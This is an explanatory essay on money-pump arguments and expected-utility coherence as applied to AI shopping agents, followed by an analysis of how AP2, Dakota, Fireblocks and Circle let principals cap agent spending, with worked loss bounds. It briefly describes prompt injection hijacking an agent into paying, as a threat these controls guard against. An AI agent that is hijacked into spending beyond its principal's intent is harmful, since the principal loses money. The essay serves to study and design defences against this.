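# Spending mandates, budget caps and approval rules as limits on what exploitable AI agents can lose

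## Exploitable preferences, coherence and selection pressure

AI agents now shop, book travel and pay bills for people and companies. The person or organisation an agent pays for is its principal, and few principals let an agent spend without limits. They set a budget, cap single payments, name the permitted sellers or ask to confirm large purchases, and software outside the agent enforces these rules. The rules are usually meant to contain error and fraud. They also bear on an older question in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and ought to choose, about what happens to an agent whose preferences are inconsistent.

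Suppose a shopping agent has a monthly budget of $90 and can choose from three pairs of headphones, A, B and C. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, where "prefers" means only that it reliably picks the first when it could have either. It starts with A. A seller offers to swap A for C for a $1 fee, and the agent accepts because it prefers C. For the same reason, it pays another dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has the headphones it started with and $3 less of its principal's money. Its preferences allow it to repeat the cycle until the budget runs out after thirty rounds.

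Without the budget, the seller could continue until the account was empty, and someone would probably notice and repair or replace the agent. The budget limits the principal's loss to $90 a month, which may be too little to give anyone a reason to repair it. This matters beyond the headphones example because a well-known argument about advanced AI relies on the expectation that losses of this kind will make agents consistent.

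Philosophers call the seller's sequence of trades a money pump: the agent accepts each trade, but together they leave it worse off by its own standards. Preferences that let someone run such a sequence are exploitable, even if each comparison behind them is reasonable. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The academic chooses the higher rank when the pay differs by $500 and the higher pay when it differs by $1,000. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract, so after three changes the academic has paid $60 and is back at the first offer. A shopping agent that chooses by star rating unless the price gap is large could be exploited in the same way.

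### Coherence and its four axioms

An agent is coherent if it chooses as if maximising the expected value of one utility function. Write u(o) for the value of an outcome o, and p(o|X) for the probability that option X ends in o. A coherent agent then ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

Σ p(o|X) u(o) ≥ Σ p(o|Y) u(o),

with the same u in every choice. The words "as if" matter, since the agent need not calculate anything. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms.

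Completeness requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, meaning that adding a cent to either option would make the agent prefer it. An agent that cannot rank a laptop against a holiday, and still cannot when a dollar is added to the laptop, has a gap in its preferences and so violates completeness. Transitivity, which the headphone agent violates, requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

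Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options not reverse the preference between them. Many people would take $1 million for certain over an even chance of $3 million, yet take a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. These choices violate independence, because the second pair is the first with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into both options. Continuity, finally, rules out outcomes so bad or so good that no odds can balance them. Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar.

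### From avoidable losses to coherent agents

The argument from exploitation to coherence has three premises. The first, exploitability, is that for each axiom of expected-utility theory, agents that break it are open to a money pump. The second, avoidance, is that highly capable AI will not be open to money pumps, because developers will put enormous work into making it competent, and paying for nothing is incompetent. The third, informativeness, is that knowing an AI system acts as an expected-utility maximiser tells us something useful about its behaviour. If all three hold, the sensible way to model advanced AI is as a maximiser of some utility function. This reasoning is still used. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, presents the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem together with the example of an agent that pays to trade round a cycle.

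The exploitability argument fails for the continuity axiom, because nobody has found a money pump against agents who violate it. Gustafsson tries to supply one for every axiom, but for continuity offers only what is "almost" a money pump. Someone who will not risk death for candy will pay a cent to remove a 10% chance of death, and the same cent to remove a 0.1% chance or one as small as the seller likes. The seller collects a fixed sum for almost nothing, but the buyer does get a small reduction in risk, so there is no guaranteed loss. Gustafsson therefore adds a requirement not to pay fixed sums for vanishingly small chances, and grants that it may be less plausible than the ban on outright exploitation. This requirement looks doubtful for a shopping agent, because a principal with a severe nut allergy may want the agent always to pay ten cents more for the safer packet.

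A formal model can handle that problem by dropping continuity or by keeping it as a simplification. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, raised a more basic objection. No theorem shows that any agent which fails to maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies, although writers on AI safety had claimed for years that one did. A dominated strategy leaves an agent worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof starts from the axioms and does not involve losses. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. The money-pump arguments remain, but they need assumptions about how agents behave. Thornley thinks the one for completeness fails, since an agent with incomplete preferences can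 refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

In a long argument in the post's comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah held in effect that the mistake was benign, because people had left out the clause "if the agent has complete and transitive preferences" and the rest stood. Thornley answered a year later, it seems correctly, that completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. Other commenters objected that decision theory deals only with outward behaviour, and that an agent which remembers what it turned down will look from outside as if its preferences were complete. Thornley replied with the example of an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla. The agent has a reason to stop if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of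 trades, so we can't use the argument to predict what an agent will do until we specify what its preferences are about.

A very powerful system could satisfy the axioms in every situation except one that never arises, and this would hardly trouble anyone who uses the coherence argument. But the argument then depends on which violations actually cause losses, and how large those losses are, rather than on the theorems.

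Thornley's objection does not apply to the headphone agent in any case. The agent's preferences form a strict cycle, and Gustafsson's money pump against cyclic preferences does not assume completeness.

### Foresight and resolve

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid the textbook money pump by reasoning backwards. Suppose it starts with A and only the last swap carries a fee. At the last offer, it would pay to exchange B for A. Accepting the middle offer, to exchange C for B, would therefore leave it with A minus the fee. It prefers C to that, so it would refuse the middle offer. Accepting the opening offer would then leave it with C, which it prefers to A, so it accepts and keeps C without paying anything.

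Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, found a pump that works on agents who reason this way, provided the exploiter keeps coming back after a refusal. However, the agent had to keep trusting that it would act rationally in the future, even after making an irrational move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness with a version in which the exploiter asks for the money up front.

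In the headphones example, the seller first proposes that the agent pay $1 to keep A and hear no more offers. If the agent declines, the seller will offer B in exchange for A. If it declines again, the seller will offer C for A. At this last stage the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. Declining B therefore means ending up with C, so the agent would take B, which it prefers to C. Declining the first offer therefore means ending up with B. The agent prefers A to B even after paying a dollar, so it pays, although it could have kept A for free by declining all three offers. At each stage, the choice that foresight recommends ends the dealings, so the argument needs no assumption about how the agent would behave after a mistake. Gustafsson shows that with a longer chain of offers, the fee can exceed $1,000,000.

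Rabinowicz accepted that an agent can escape the pump by resolving to refuse all three offers and then doing so. Gustafsson examines six versions of this resoluteness from the literature and rejects all of them as defences of cyclic preferences. An agent that sticks to its plan at the last offer turns down C while preferring C, all things considered, and Gustafsson counts acting against one's own preference at the moment of choice as irrational. An agent that changes its preferences to match the plan does escape, but then "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments", because the agent had to give up its old preferences. An agent that makes itself unable to accept later offers uses an option missing from the original problem, and if that option were included, the exploiter could attach a price to it. Gustafsson thinks an agent that simply hates being pumped is worrying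 about a sunk cost.

These arguments concern what is rational, but a forecast about AI depends on what developers will build and keep. A programmer can make an agent log its refusals and abide by them, and whether a philosopher would call that irrational doesn't affect how much money the agent has. Thornley makes much the same point about one of Gustafsson's principles, which says that the merits of a choice depend only on the options still ahead. He thinks the principle is easy to doubt as a claim about how advanced agents will in fact be disposed to behave. A budget differs from a policy of abiding by past refusals because it binds the agent without any resolve on the agent's part.

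### Would capable agents avoid the losses?

Even if violating any of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, capable agents might still have exploitable preferences, as some very capable organisations do. Suppose three directors must choose between suppliers X, Y and Z. One ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies under fierce competition still decide by majority vote, so either hardly anyone tries to pump a board, or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses from being pumped.

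Intelligence may do less than expected to make preferences coherent. Humans violate the axioms in ways that many animals mostly do not. A mind that draws finer distinctions has more preferences that can conflict with each other.

The gains from being unexploitable are also smaller than they look. A money pump costs the agent nothing until somebody runs it, and the exploiter has to know about the cycle in the agent's preferences, want to use it, and have the goods to trade. Perfect consistency would not make the agent safe either, because a seller who wants the principal's $90 can post fake reviews or lie about the battery life, and an expected-utility maximiser that believes the false information will pay.

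Making an agent's preferences coherent also has drawbacks. Developers who work on removing preference cycles have less time to teach the agent to spot fake reviews. Full expected-utility maximisation over a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable, so real systems can at best approximate it. When AI systems help train their successors, a system with cyclic preferences can produce a consistent successor only by leaving out one of its own preferences. The successor will then sometimes pay for what the original system considers the wrong thing.

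Some selection pressure remains, but it supports only the more modest premise that agents will tend to lose their exploitable preferences where the resulting losses are likely in situations they actually meet and large enough to be worth fixing. The size of the loss therefore matters a great deal, and a spending limit directly affects it.

### Incoherence as a force

Saying that an agent maximises some utility function is uninformative, because any behaviour maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. The headphone agent, for example, may like trading, in which case its three trades could have been worth the $3 it paid.

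Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answers that an agent's coherence depends on whether its behaviour fits the preferences that actually produce it, not on whether an outsider can excuse the behaviour. In her example, a shopping assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week, agrees to a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It ends up paying $6 a week without the morning classes it had agreed to pay extra for. One could invent a taste that explains these choices. But if the assistant just wants its user to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it is wasting money by its own standard and has a reason to change.

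When an agent spends someone else's money, its choices can also be judged by that person's preferences. Grace imagines a user who would refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and an AI that buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent, since it may value red balls more on Tuesdays. But the user and the AI together have still done worse than they could have, and the user has as much reason to want the AI changed as if it had lost the money in a cycle of trades.

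Grace does not claim to know how strong this force is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, though she adds that engineers have often done quickly what evolution did slowly. According to a companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency, the realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the problem a priority, the prospect of loss moves it towards consistency, and it can alter its own preferences. It could instead conclude that losing money is fine, since each trade was an improvement. Similar conditions may apply to outsiders with power over the agent, such as its makers. AI Impacts concludes that, for all anyone knows, the force may act "so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

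### Three routes of selection

Grace notes that coherence arguments do not change agents by themselves; something has to respond to the losses. She names three possibilities: the agent reforms itself, the process that produces agents favours coherent ones, or coherent agents win in competition. For agents that handle money, it helps to treat the last two together as selection pressure, meaning any process that makes agents with smaller losses more common. This pressure can work through training, the choices of developers and users, or the growth of an agent's own capital.

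When developers train an agent on outcomes, they have it attempt many tasks, score the results, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This affects wasteful spending only if the score counts money spent. An agent that earns full marks for delivering headphones A will learn nothing from having bought them three times. For the agent to learn to avoid a money pump, the tasks must also include a seller who runs one, or something that has the same effect by accident.

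Training can push an agent towards parts of coherence even if the agent never loses anything to exploitation. People who compare answers for preference data generally have to pick a winner and cannot say that the two are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises this practice as a flaw at the start of alignment work. A model that learns from such data is under some pressure towards completeness even if nobody has ever money-pumped it. Thornley likewise allows that standard training may produce expected-utility maximisers for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

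Developers and users exert selection pressure when they compare agents and keep the better one, even if they don't understand the agents' preferences. Levine mentions a trading bot that outperforms a human trader although its creators cannot say what makes it profitable. People adopt it because of its results, and anyone who refuses to use it loses to those who do. But this kind of selection requires someone to check the results. The gym assistant's user loses a dollar or two a week, on a bank statement with forty other lines, and will keep using the assistant if they never work out that the evening deal undid the upgrade.

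Selection through capital growth requires the least human attention. When an agent trades with its own fund and reinvests its earnings, losses shrink the fund and reduce the agent's share of later trade, even if nobody checks the balance. This works only to the extent that the losses come out of the agent's own fund. If someone else covers them, the fund doesn't shrink, and selection is left to whoever paid.

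On every route, then, a loss has to affect a training score, the judgement of a person who can switch agents, or a balance that limits what the agent does next. The possible size of the loss depends on what the agent may pay, which principals control with four kinds of rule. A per-transaction limit caps each payment. A budget caps the agent's total spending over a stated period or under one authorisation. An allowlist is the set of payees the agent may pay. An approval threshold is the amount above which a human must confirm a payment. Principals can set these rules in a mandate, a signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay, which software can check before any money moves.

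## What payment protocols and wallets let a user limit

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, in September 2025. Early AP2 documentation deferred support for recurring payments and purchases made in the user's absence, but version 0.2 covers both. Google released that version in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, as Nawrocki (2026) reported in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

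Specifications like this one define what a user can limit and who must check the limit, but they are not evidence that companies do these checks correctly.

### A purchase in the user's absence

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who asks a shopping agent to buy a pair of limited-edition sneakers for at most $200. The agent first drafts two mandates, a checkout mandate covering which items it may buy and from whom, and a payment mandate covering how much it may pay, to whom and by what means. Both are open at this stage, meaning they set conditions but don't authorise a specific payment.

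The agent sends the drafts to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model, such as a wallet app or a separate part of the shopping app. The trusted surface shows the user the conditions, asks for a fingerprint or something similar, and signs both mandates. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the matching private key. In the sample they expire after an hour, in line with AP2's advice to choose the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish.

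The user can now leave. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout with the items and the price. The agent then writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate, which authorise only this cart and this payment, and signs them with its own key. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which holds the user's payment details and may be a digital wallet. If $199 meets the user's conditions, the credential provider releases a payment token. The agent sends the token and the open and closed checkout mandates to the merchant, which checks that the cart contains what the user allowed. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this checkout before taking the money, and signed receipts go back to the agent and the credential provider.

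All of this checking has to run in deterministic code, ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this even of a merchant or credential provider that uses a language model for everything else. The protocol assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which text on a web page or in a message hijacks the agent, and it treats every language model in the transaction as a potential attacker. The same precaution works for an agent with exploitable preferences, because a $201 payment fails whether someone has tricked the agent, the agent has misread the price, or it prefers this pair to the last one.

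However, the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs. If it proposes a $500 limit for $200 sneakers, only a user who reads the screen will stop it. One company can also fill several or all of the roles. If the maker of the shopping agent runs the trusted surface and acts as credential provider, it checks its own agent's spending. A merchant that processes its own payments receives the open payment mandate, which includes the user's maximum. It learns the maximum too late to raise the price of these sneakers, but if the mandate allows repeat purchases, the merchant could charge all of it next time.

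AP2 has no "ask me above $50" condition, but a user can get much the same effect by setting the maximum at $50, since the agent then needs a direct signature for anything more expensive. Merchants and credential providers can also require the user's approval. Their software must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed, and it can return an error that sends the agent to the user for approval of the exact purchase. A merchant can require confirmation when the request is too vague to match to a product.

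### The conditions in a payment mandate

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight kinds of constraint. All are optional, so a mandate imposes only the limits the user has included.

The amount range limits each transaction. A payment passes if it is in the same currency as the range and falls between the optional minimum and the maximum. Under a $200 maximum, a $199 payment passes, but a €150 payment fails because it is in a different currency.

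The payee in the closed payment mandate has to appear on the list of allowed payees. AP2's example entry for this list gives a seller's name and website but omits the identifier that every merchant record is meant to contain. Software that matched on names alone might accept an impostor with the same name.

An open checkout mandate can include its own list of merchants and a list of acceptable items that the cart must match exactly. In one of AP2's examples, the cart must contain one pair of socks and either red or blue shoes, so a cart with both pairs of shoes or without socks fails. A list like this would stop the headphone seller if the user had listed only A. It wouldn't protect a user who would be happy with any of the three pairs and lists them all, because every item in the cycle is then acceptable.

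The execution date sets the earliest and latest day for the payment, for instance 31 March and 30 April 2026. If a closed mandate has no date, the payment happens at once. The user can also restrict which card or account is used and which payment company handles a transfer. Tying the payment mandate to one open checkout mandate prevents the agent from spending the money on a different task.

The budget test depends on past payments. If the agent has already spent S under the mandate and the budget is B, a new payment of a passes only if

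S + a ≤ B,

and S then rises by a. The budget covers the whole life of the mandate and never resets. A user who wants to allow $90 a month therefore has to sign a new mandate each month, or settle for a single payment of up to $90 every month. The budget also counts gross spending. The test has no step for subtracting refunds, so an agent that returned a $60 pair of headphones could not then buy a $50 pair under the same mandate.

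AP2 pairs the budget with a recurrence condition, which lets the agent use one mandate repeatedly. The user chooses a frequency, from daily to annually or on demand, and may set a maximum number of payments. A new payment passes if enough time has gone by since the last one and the count is within the maximum. AP2's example is a monthly payment with a maximum of twelve. Programmers could implement this differently, because AP2 doesn't specify whether a month means thirty days or a calendar month. It's also unclear whether the "current occurrences" that the test compares with the maximum include the payment under review, and if they don't, a thirteenth payment passes.

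### Who keeps the running total

Software can check an amount, a payee or a date from the mandates alone. A budget or a recurrence condition depends on earlier payments, so somebody has to keep a record of them. AP2 requires this record but doesn't specify who keeps it.

The credential provider is the natural candidate to keep the spending total. It must check every payment condition before it releases a token, and AP2 requires it to store payment receipts. A receipt shows whether a payment succeeded and which closed mandate it belongs to, but not the amount, so the provider must also keep the closed mandates. The shopping agent stores its mandates and receipts too, and after each successful payment it reduces what the open mandate still allows. But AP2's designers regard the agent as a potential attacker, so they can hardly rely on a total that only the agent keeps.

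Even a careful credential provider may see only part of an agent's spending. AP2's example of allowed payment methods lists a card and an account on UPI, India's instant payment system, in the same mandate. If different companies hold the two and don't share records, each could approve purchases up to the full budget, so an agent could spend $180 under a $90 limit.

Timing can cause a similar problem, because an agent might submit two purchases before anyone has counted the first. AP2 prohibits the agent from presenting an open mandate again until it has received a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping payments but don't have to. One passage in AP2 assigns the duty to wait to the "non-deterministic portion" of the shopping agent, which would be the language model. This is presumably a mistake, since AP2's implementation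 advice is to have deterministic code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

Taken literally, the prohibition would also stop an agent from ever using a mandate again after a successful payment, because a successful payment produces no rejection receipt. Yet the recurrence condition exists to allow that reuse. On the checkout side, the test for the item list doesn't support spreading one mandate over several purchases either. Developers may therefore guess differently about what the designers meant.

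According to AP2, checking the constraints leaves the worst-case impact of a bad choice "strictly bounded". This claim is fair for a single payment with a maximum amount, but for a series of payments under a budget, it holds only if whoever approves the next payment has the correct total spent so far.

The card industry has run into the same problem. EMVCo, a standards body owned by American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa, published a draft framework for agents' card payments on 1 September 2026. In its announcement, EMVCo (2026) said that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a shared "state", a record that all the companies involved in a payment can consult. A signature proving that the user allowed the agent to spend $90 doesn't show that the agent has already spent $85 of it.

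EMVCo's draft framework would add a layer of "Intent Services", where payment companies register a user's instructions, look them up during a purchase and keep them up to date afterwards. In an account published by EMVCo, Clinton Allen, who chairs its task force on agentic payments, presents this as a complement to cryptographic proof of what the user authorised. The framework creates no new requirements for subscription merchants, as Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* points out, and EMVCo was still developing it in October, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

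### Cents or dollars

AP2's documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in whole cents, but its example gives a minimum of 10.00 and a maximum of 100.50 in US dollars. Read as cents, that range would be ten cents to just over a dollar. The budget has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. Amounts in closed payment mandates are in cents, so 27999 means $279.99. The sneaker sample also uses cents, with a maximum of 20000 and a payment of 19900, but its decoded checkout gives the price as 199.0.

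Suppose an app follows the example and writes a $1,000 budget as 1000.00, but the credential provider's software compares it with payments in cents. The software then reads the budget as $10, so the first attempt to buy the sneakers fails and someone investigates.

The opposite mistake is harder to notice. An app that writes the same budget in cents will send 100000. If the credential provider reads this as dollars and converts payments to dollars before adding them up, the agent can spend $100,000. Legitimate purchases go through as usual, so nobody has a reason to suspect anything until the agent overspends. For the headphone agent, a $90 budget would become $9,000. Strict software would reject 100.50 as a maximum payment because that field accepts only whole numbers, but the budget field accepts decimals, so the same entry there would not cause an error.

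These discrepancies were still in the documentation in late August 2026, when version 0.2 was still current. Any correction will probably come through the FIDO Alliance. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the alliance announced two initiatives on 28 April, one on how users delegate actions to agents securely and another on specifications for purchases by agents. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, which will evaluate and further develop AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a Mastercard framework that the FIDO Alliance describes as co-developed with Google and designed to work with AP2. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* still lists the resulting specifications as work in progress, so other companies may substantially rewrite AP2 after developers have built on it.

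### Wallets that do their own counting

A company that runs the wallet can avoid much of this by tracking the total spent itself. Dakota, whose platform moves stablecoins (crypto tokens that track a currency) and bank payments for businesses, offers mandates of this kind in an early-access version. The customer can set a maximum per payment, list up to 32 payees, and cap the amount or number of payments per day, week or month, or over the mandate's lifetime. The periods follow the calendar, so an agent with a monthly limit can spend all of it on 31 January and again on 1 February.

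Dakota's *Amend a mandate* distinguishes two kinds of budget. A per-payee limit gives each payee its own allowance, so a limit of 10,000 with three payees permits 30,000 in total. An overall limit caps the agent's total spending under the mandate. If the customer sets both, Dakota enforces both. AP2's budget is an overall limit, and the protocol has no way to give each seller a separate allowance within one mandate.

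Dakota lets a customer add a payee to a mandate only if the mandate has an overall limit on the amount or number of payments, because each new payee brings a new allowance. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, since the new payee starts with an unused allowance. A customer can always remove a payee.

At first, Dakota customers could change a limit only by canceling the mandate and creating another, which silently reset the agent's spending total to zero. Customers can now amend the mandate, and what the agent has already spent that period counts toward the new limit. An agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit has 11,000 left if the limit rises to 20,000. If the customer lowers the limit below what the agent has already spent, the agent can't pay anyone until the next period. Dakota tells developers to warn users about this, because they may not expect a lower limit to stop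 all payments.

Dakota's documentation is inconsistent about whether an amendment can change the type of payee. One passage allows the change, for example from listed recipients to anyone, provided the mandate has an overall limit. Another requires the type to match the current version exactly. A customer who relies on the stricter passage could be wrong about who the agent may pay, but the overall limit would still apply.

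Dakota reports how much of a mandate's budget is left so that agents can plan. Dakota's *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* gives the example of a mandate with a limit of 20,000. The agent has made three payments totalling 4,500 and scheduled another of 1,000, so the report shows 14,500 remaining. Scheduled payments count in the month when they fall due. The report doesn't reserve any money, so another payment may use up the remainder before the agent acts on it. Dakota therefore checks the mandate again when each payment goes out. It refuses the payment if it can't add up the past amounts because one of them is corrupt.

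Each mandate names one signer, usually the agent's, and someone else with signing authority at the customer has to approve the mandate when it is created or changed. Dakota's *Mandate Signing* calls this dual control. It prevents an agent from approving its own mandate, but the mandate doesn't require the agent to ask for approval before making an unusually large payment within the limits.

Dakota's *Let agents move money, without losing control* advertises rules that "cannot be jailbroken, prompt-injected, or hallucinated around". This is plausible for the limits, since Dakota's own systems apply them and a persuasive message to the agent doesn't change the running total. But the customer has to trust Dakota with a lot. In the early-access version for hosted agents, Dakota manages both the agent's signing key and the running total.

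Cards are harder to limit in this way. When someone pays by card, the issuer authorises an amount and places a hold on it, and the merchant collects the money later. Dakota also issues cards, and its documented card events include payments that settle with no prior hold. Dakota keeps a separate figure for money that merchants collected without authorisation, including amounts above the original hold. An issuer that checked an agent's budget only when authorising payments would miss this money.

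Fireblocks, which safeguards cryptographic keys for businesses, offers all four kinds of rule for agents that pay through x402, a protocol for buying web services automatically. According to Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, a company can set a per-purchase limit, a budget, a list of approved vendors and an approval step for large amounts. The agent never holds the private keys and has no spending limit of its own. Fireblocks applies the company's rules to each payment the agent requests before signing it.

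Circle, which issues the stablecoins USDC and EURC, gives agents a wallet with transfer limits, allowlists and blocklists. A global limit caps how much of the two currencies the agent moves. According to Circle's *Custom policies*, it doesn't restrict which contracts (blockchain programs that can hold and move money) the agent calls. To control that, the user has to add an allowlist of contracts.

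Many contracts require the agent to approve a withdrawal before a trade. Circle counts the full approved amount against the agent's limit at that point, even if the contract takes less, so an agent that approves $500 for a $20 trade uses up $500 of its limit. Counting only the $20 would be more convenient, but it would leave out $480 that the contract might still withdraw. Circle also asks for a code from a second email before it changes a policy, so an agent with access to the wallet but not to the user's inbox can't raise its own limit.

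| Design | Per-transaction limit | Budget | Allowlist | Approval threshold | Who enforces the rules | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | Yes | Yes, for the life of the mandate | Yes, for payees and for merchants at checkout | No separate rule; payments above the maximum need a new signature | Credential provider and card network for payments; merchant for items | Required, but with no assigned keeper |
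| Dakota mandates | Yes | Yes, per payee and overall, by day, week, month or lifetime | Yes, up to 32 payees | Not in the mandate; a second signer approves the mandate and its changes | Dakota, when each payment goes out | Dakota keeps it, per payee and overall |
| Fireblocks x402 controls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fireblocks, before it signs a payment | Fireblocks is in a position to keep it, since it signs every payment |

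A wallet company can reliably count what an agent spends from its wallet because every payment passes through its systems, but it can't count what the agent spends from other accounts. An agent with a $90 mandate on its user's credit card and a 90 USDC mandate on a Dakota wallet can therefore spend about $180 without exceeding either limit.

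## How much an exploitable agent can lose under each rule

If a single mandate covers everything an agent spends and someone keeps an accurate running total, the limits alone determine the most its principal can lose, regardless of the agent's preferences or how clever the sellers are. This maximum, called the loss bound, is the total lost if the agent spends as much as the rules permit and gets nothing of value in return.

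### Deriving the loss bound

Consider one period, such as a month, and call the agent's spending in it S. A budget of B means that S ≤ B. If the agent can make at most n payments of at most c each, then S ≤ n × c. If it can pay only k sellers, and none of them may receive more than p, then S ≤ k × p. Spending has to satisfy all of these conditions, so it can't exceed the smallest of the three amounts. Adding up T periods gives

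loss ≤ T × min(B, n × c, k × p).

A limit on spending limits loss to the same amount, assuming that the goods don't have negative value and that buying them creates no further obligations. A $1 trial that turns into a year's contract would break the second assumption.

Suppose that each month an agent can spend up to $90 in total, make at most ten payments of up to $20, and pay each of three permitted sellers up to $25. These rules limit monthly losses to $90, $200 and $75 respectively, so the agent can lose at most $75 a month, or $900 a year. Cutting the budget to $80 would not reduce the worst-case loss. Adding a fourth seller would raise the $75 limit to $100, and the $90 budget would then set the maximum loss. Replacing one of the three sellers mid-month has the same effect, because the calculation must include every seller the agent could pay during the month.

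Sometimes the most an agent can spend is less than the bound. With three payments of up to $20 and two sellers capped at $25 each, the formula gives $50. But if the agent pays both sellers, one of them receives only one payment, so the agent can spend at most $25 plus $20, or $45. A principal can still safely rely on the formula because it overestimates the maximum.

The budget term also depends on an accurate running total. If two $60 requests arrive together when $90 remains, each could pass the check, and the agent would spend $120. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, prevents this by having software check a request and reserve the amount in one step.

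Losses on metered services are harder to limit because nobody knows the price until the work is finished. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 cases of language-model agents overrunning their budgets. It describes software that reserves a deliberately high cost estimate before each model call and refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget. This works as long as the provider doesn't change its rates during the session. Software that only checks whether any budget is left lets the final payment exceed the budget, which raises the bound from B to almost B + c.

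An agent may also pass part of its budget to a helper. *Concordat* (2026), software for coordinating language-model agents, subtracts the helper's allowance from the first agent's, so the two can't spend the same money. But an early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $90 could have given its helper minus $50 and kept $140 for itself. The next version fixed this.

### When a limit is missing

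A limit the user leaves out counts as infinite in the formula. If an agent has a $20 per-transaction limit but no budget and no cap on the number of payments or on spending per seller, only the account balance limits its losses. With $5,000 in the account, it could make 250 payments of $20. On a credit card, the credit limit replaces the balance.

AP2 makes both the budget and the maximum number of payments optional, so users can easily create an on-demand mandate that sets only an amount range and has no limit on total spending until it expires. A cap on the number of payments alone doesn't limit the total either, as Dakota warns developers, because ten payments could be for $5 or $500 each.

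A per-transaction limit protects against a single large payment, such as the fee of over $1,000,000 in *Money-Pump Arguments*. With a $200 limit, the seller could still ask for $200 one day and another $200 the next.

A monthly budget limits how much an agent can lose each month, but not how much it can lose over its lifetime. An agent with $90 a month can lose $1,080 in a year and $5,400 in five. The most it can lose is the budget multiplied by T, which in practice is the number of periods that pass before someone stops the agent. A user who reads the statements every quarter therefore risks $270, while one who never reads them risks $90 for every month the agent runs.

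If the budget renews on the first of each month, the agent could lose $270 in thirty days, from 31 January to 1 March in a non-leap year. *AESP* prevents this by using rolling totals, counted back from the moment of each payment, to keep spending in any month-long period within the limit. AP2's budget never renews, so T is always one for a single mandate.

### The swap cycle, counted gross and net

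The same budget can permit very different losses, depending on how the seller arranges the trades. For example, if the agent that prefers headphones A to B, B to C, and C to A has a $1,000 budget and a seller charges $2 per swap, the agent can pay for 500 swaps. Starting with A, it goes through 166 cycles and makes two more swaps. It has then spent the whole $1,000 and holds B, which it likes less than A.

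The seller could also carry out each swap as a purchase and a sale. The agent buys the pair it prefers for $100, then sells its old pair back for $98. Each round still costs $2. But if the budget counts gross payments, each round uses up $100 of it, and the agent has to stop after ten rounds with a loss of $20.

If the budget counts net payments, the $98 goes back into the allowance and each round uses only $2. The agent needs $100 of allowance to start a round. After 450 rounds it has used $900 and has $100 left, enough for one more purchase, so it stops after 451 rounds with a loss of $902.

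The table gives both versions of the pump under four rules, for an agent whose account holds $5,000. All the amounts are illustrative.

| Rule in force | $2 fee for each swap | Buy at $100, sell back at $98 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 per-transaction limit only | 2,500 swaps, $5,000 lost | 2,451 rounds, $4,902 lost |
| $1,000 budget, counted gross | 500 swaps, $1,000 lost | 10 rounds, $20 lost |
| $1,000 budget, counted net | 500 swaps, $1,000 lost | 451 rounds, $902 lost |
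| At most 20 payments | 20 swaps, $40 lost | 20 rounds, $40 lost |

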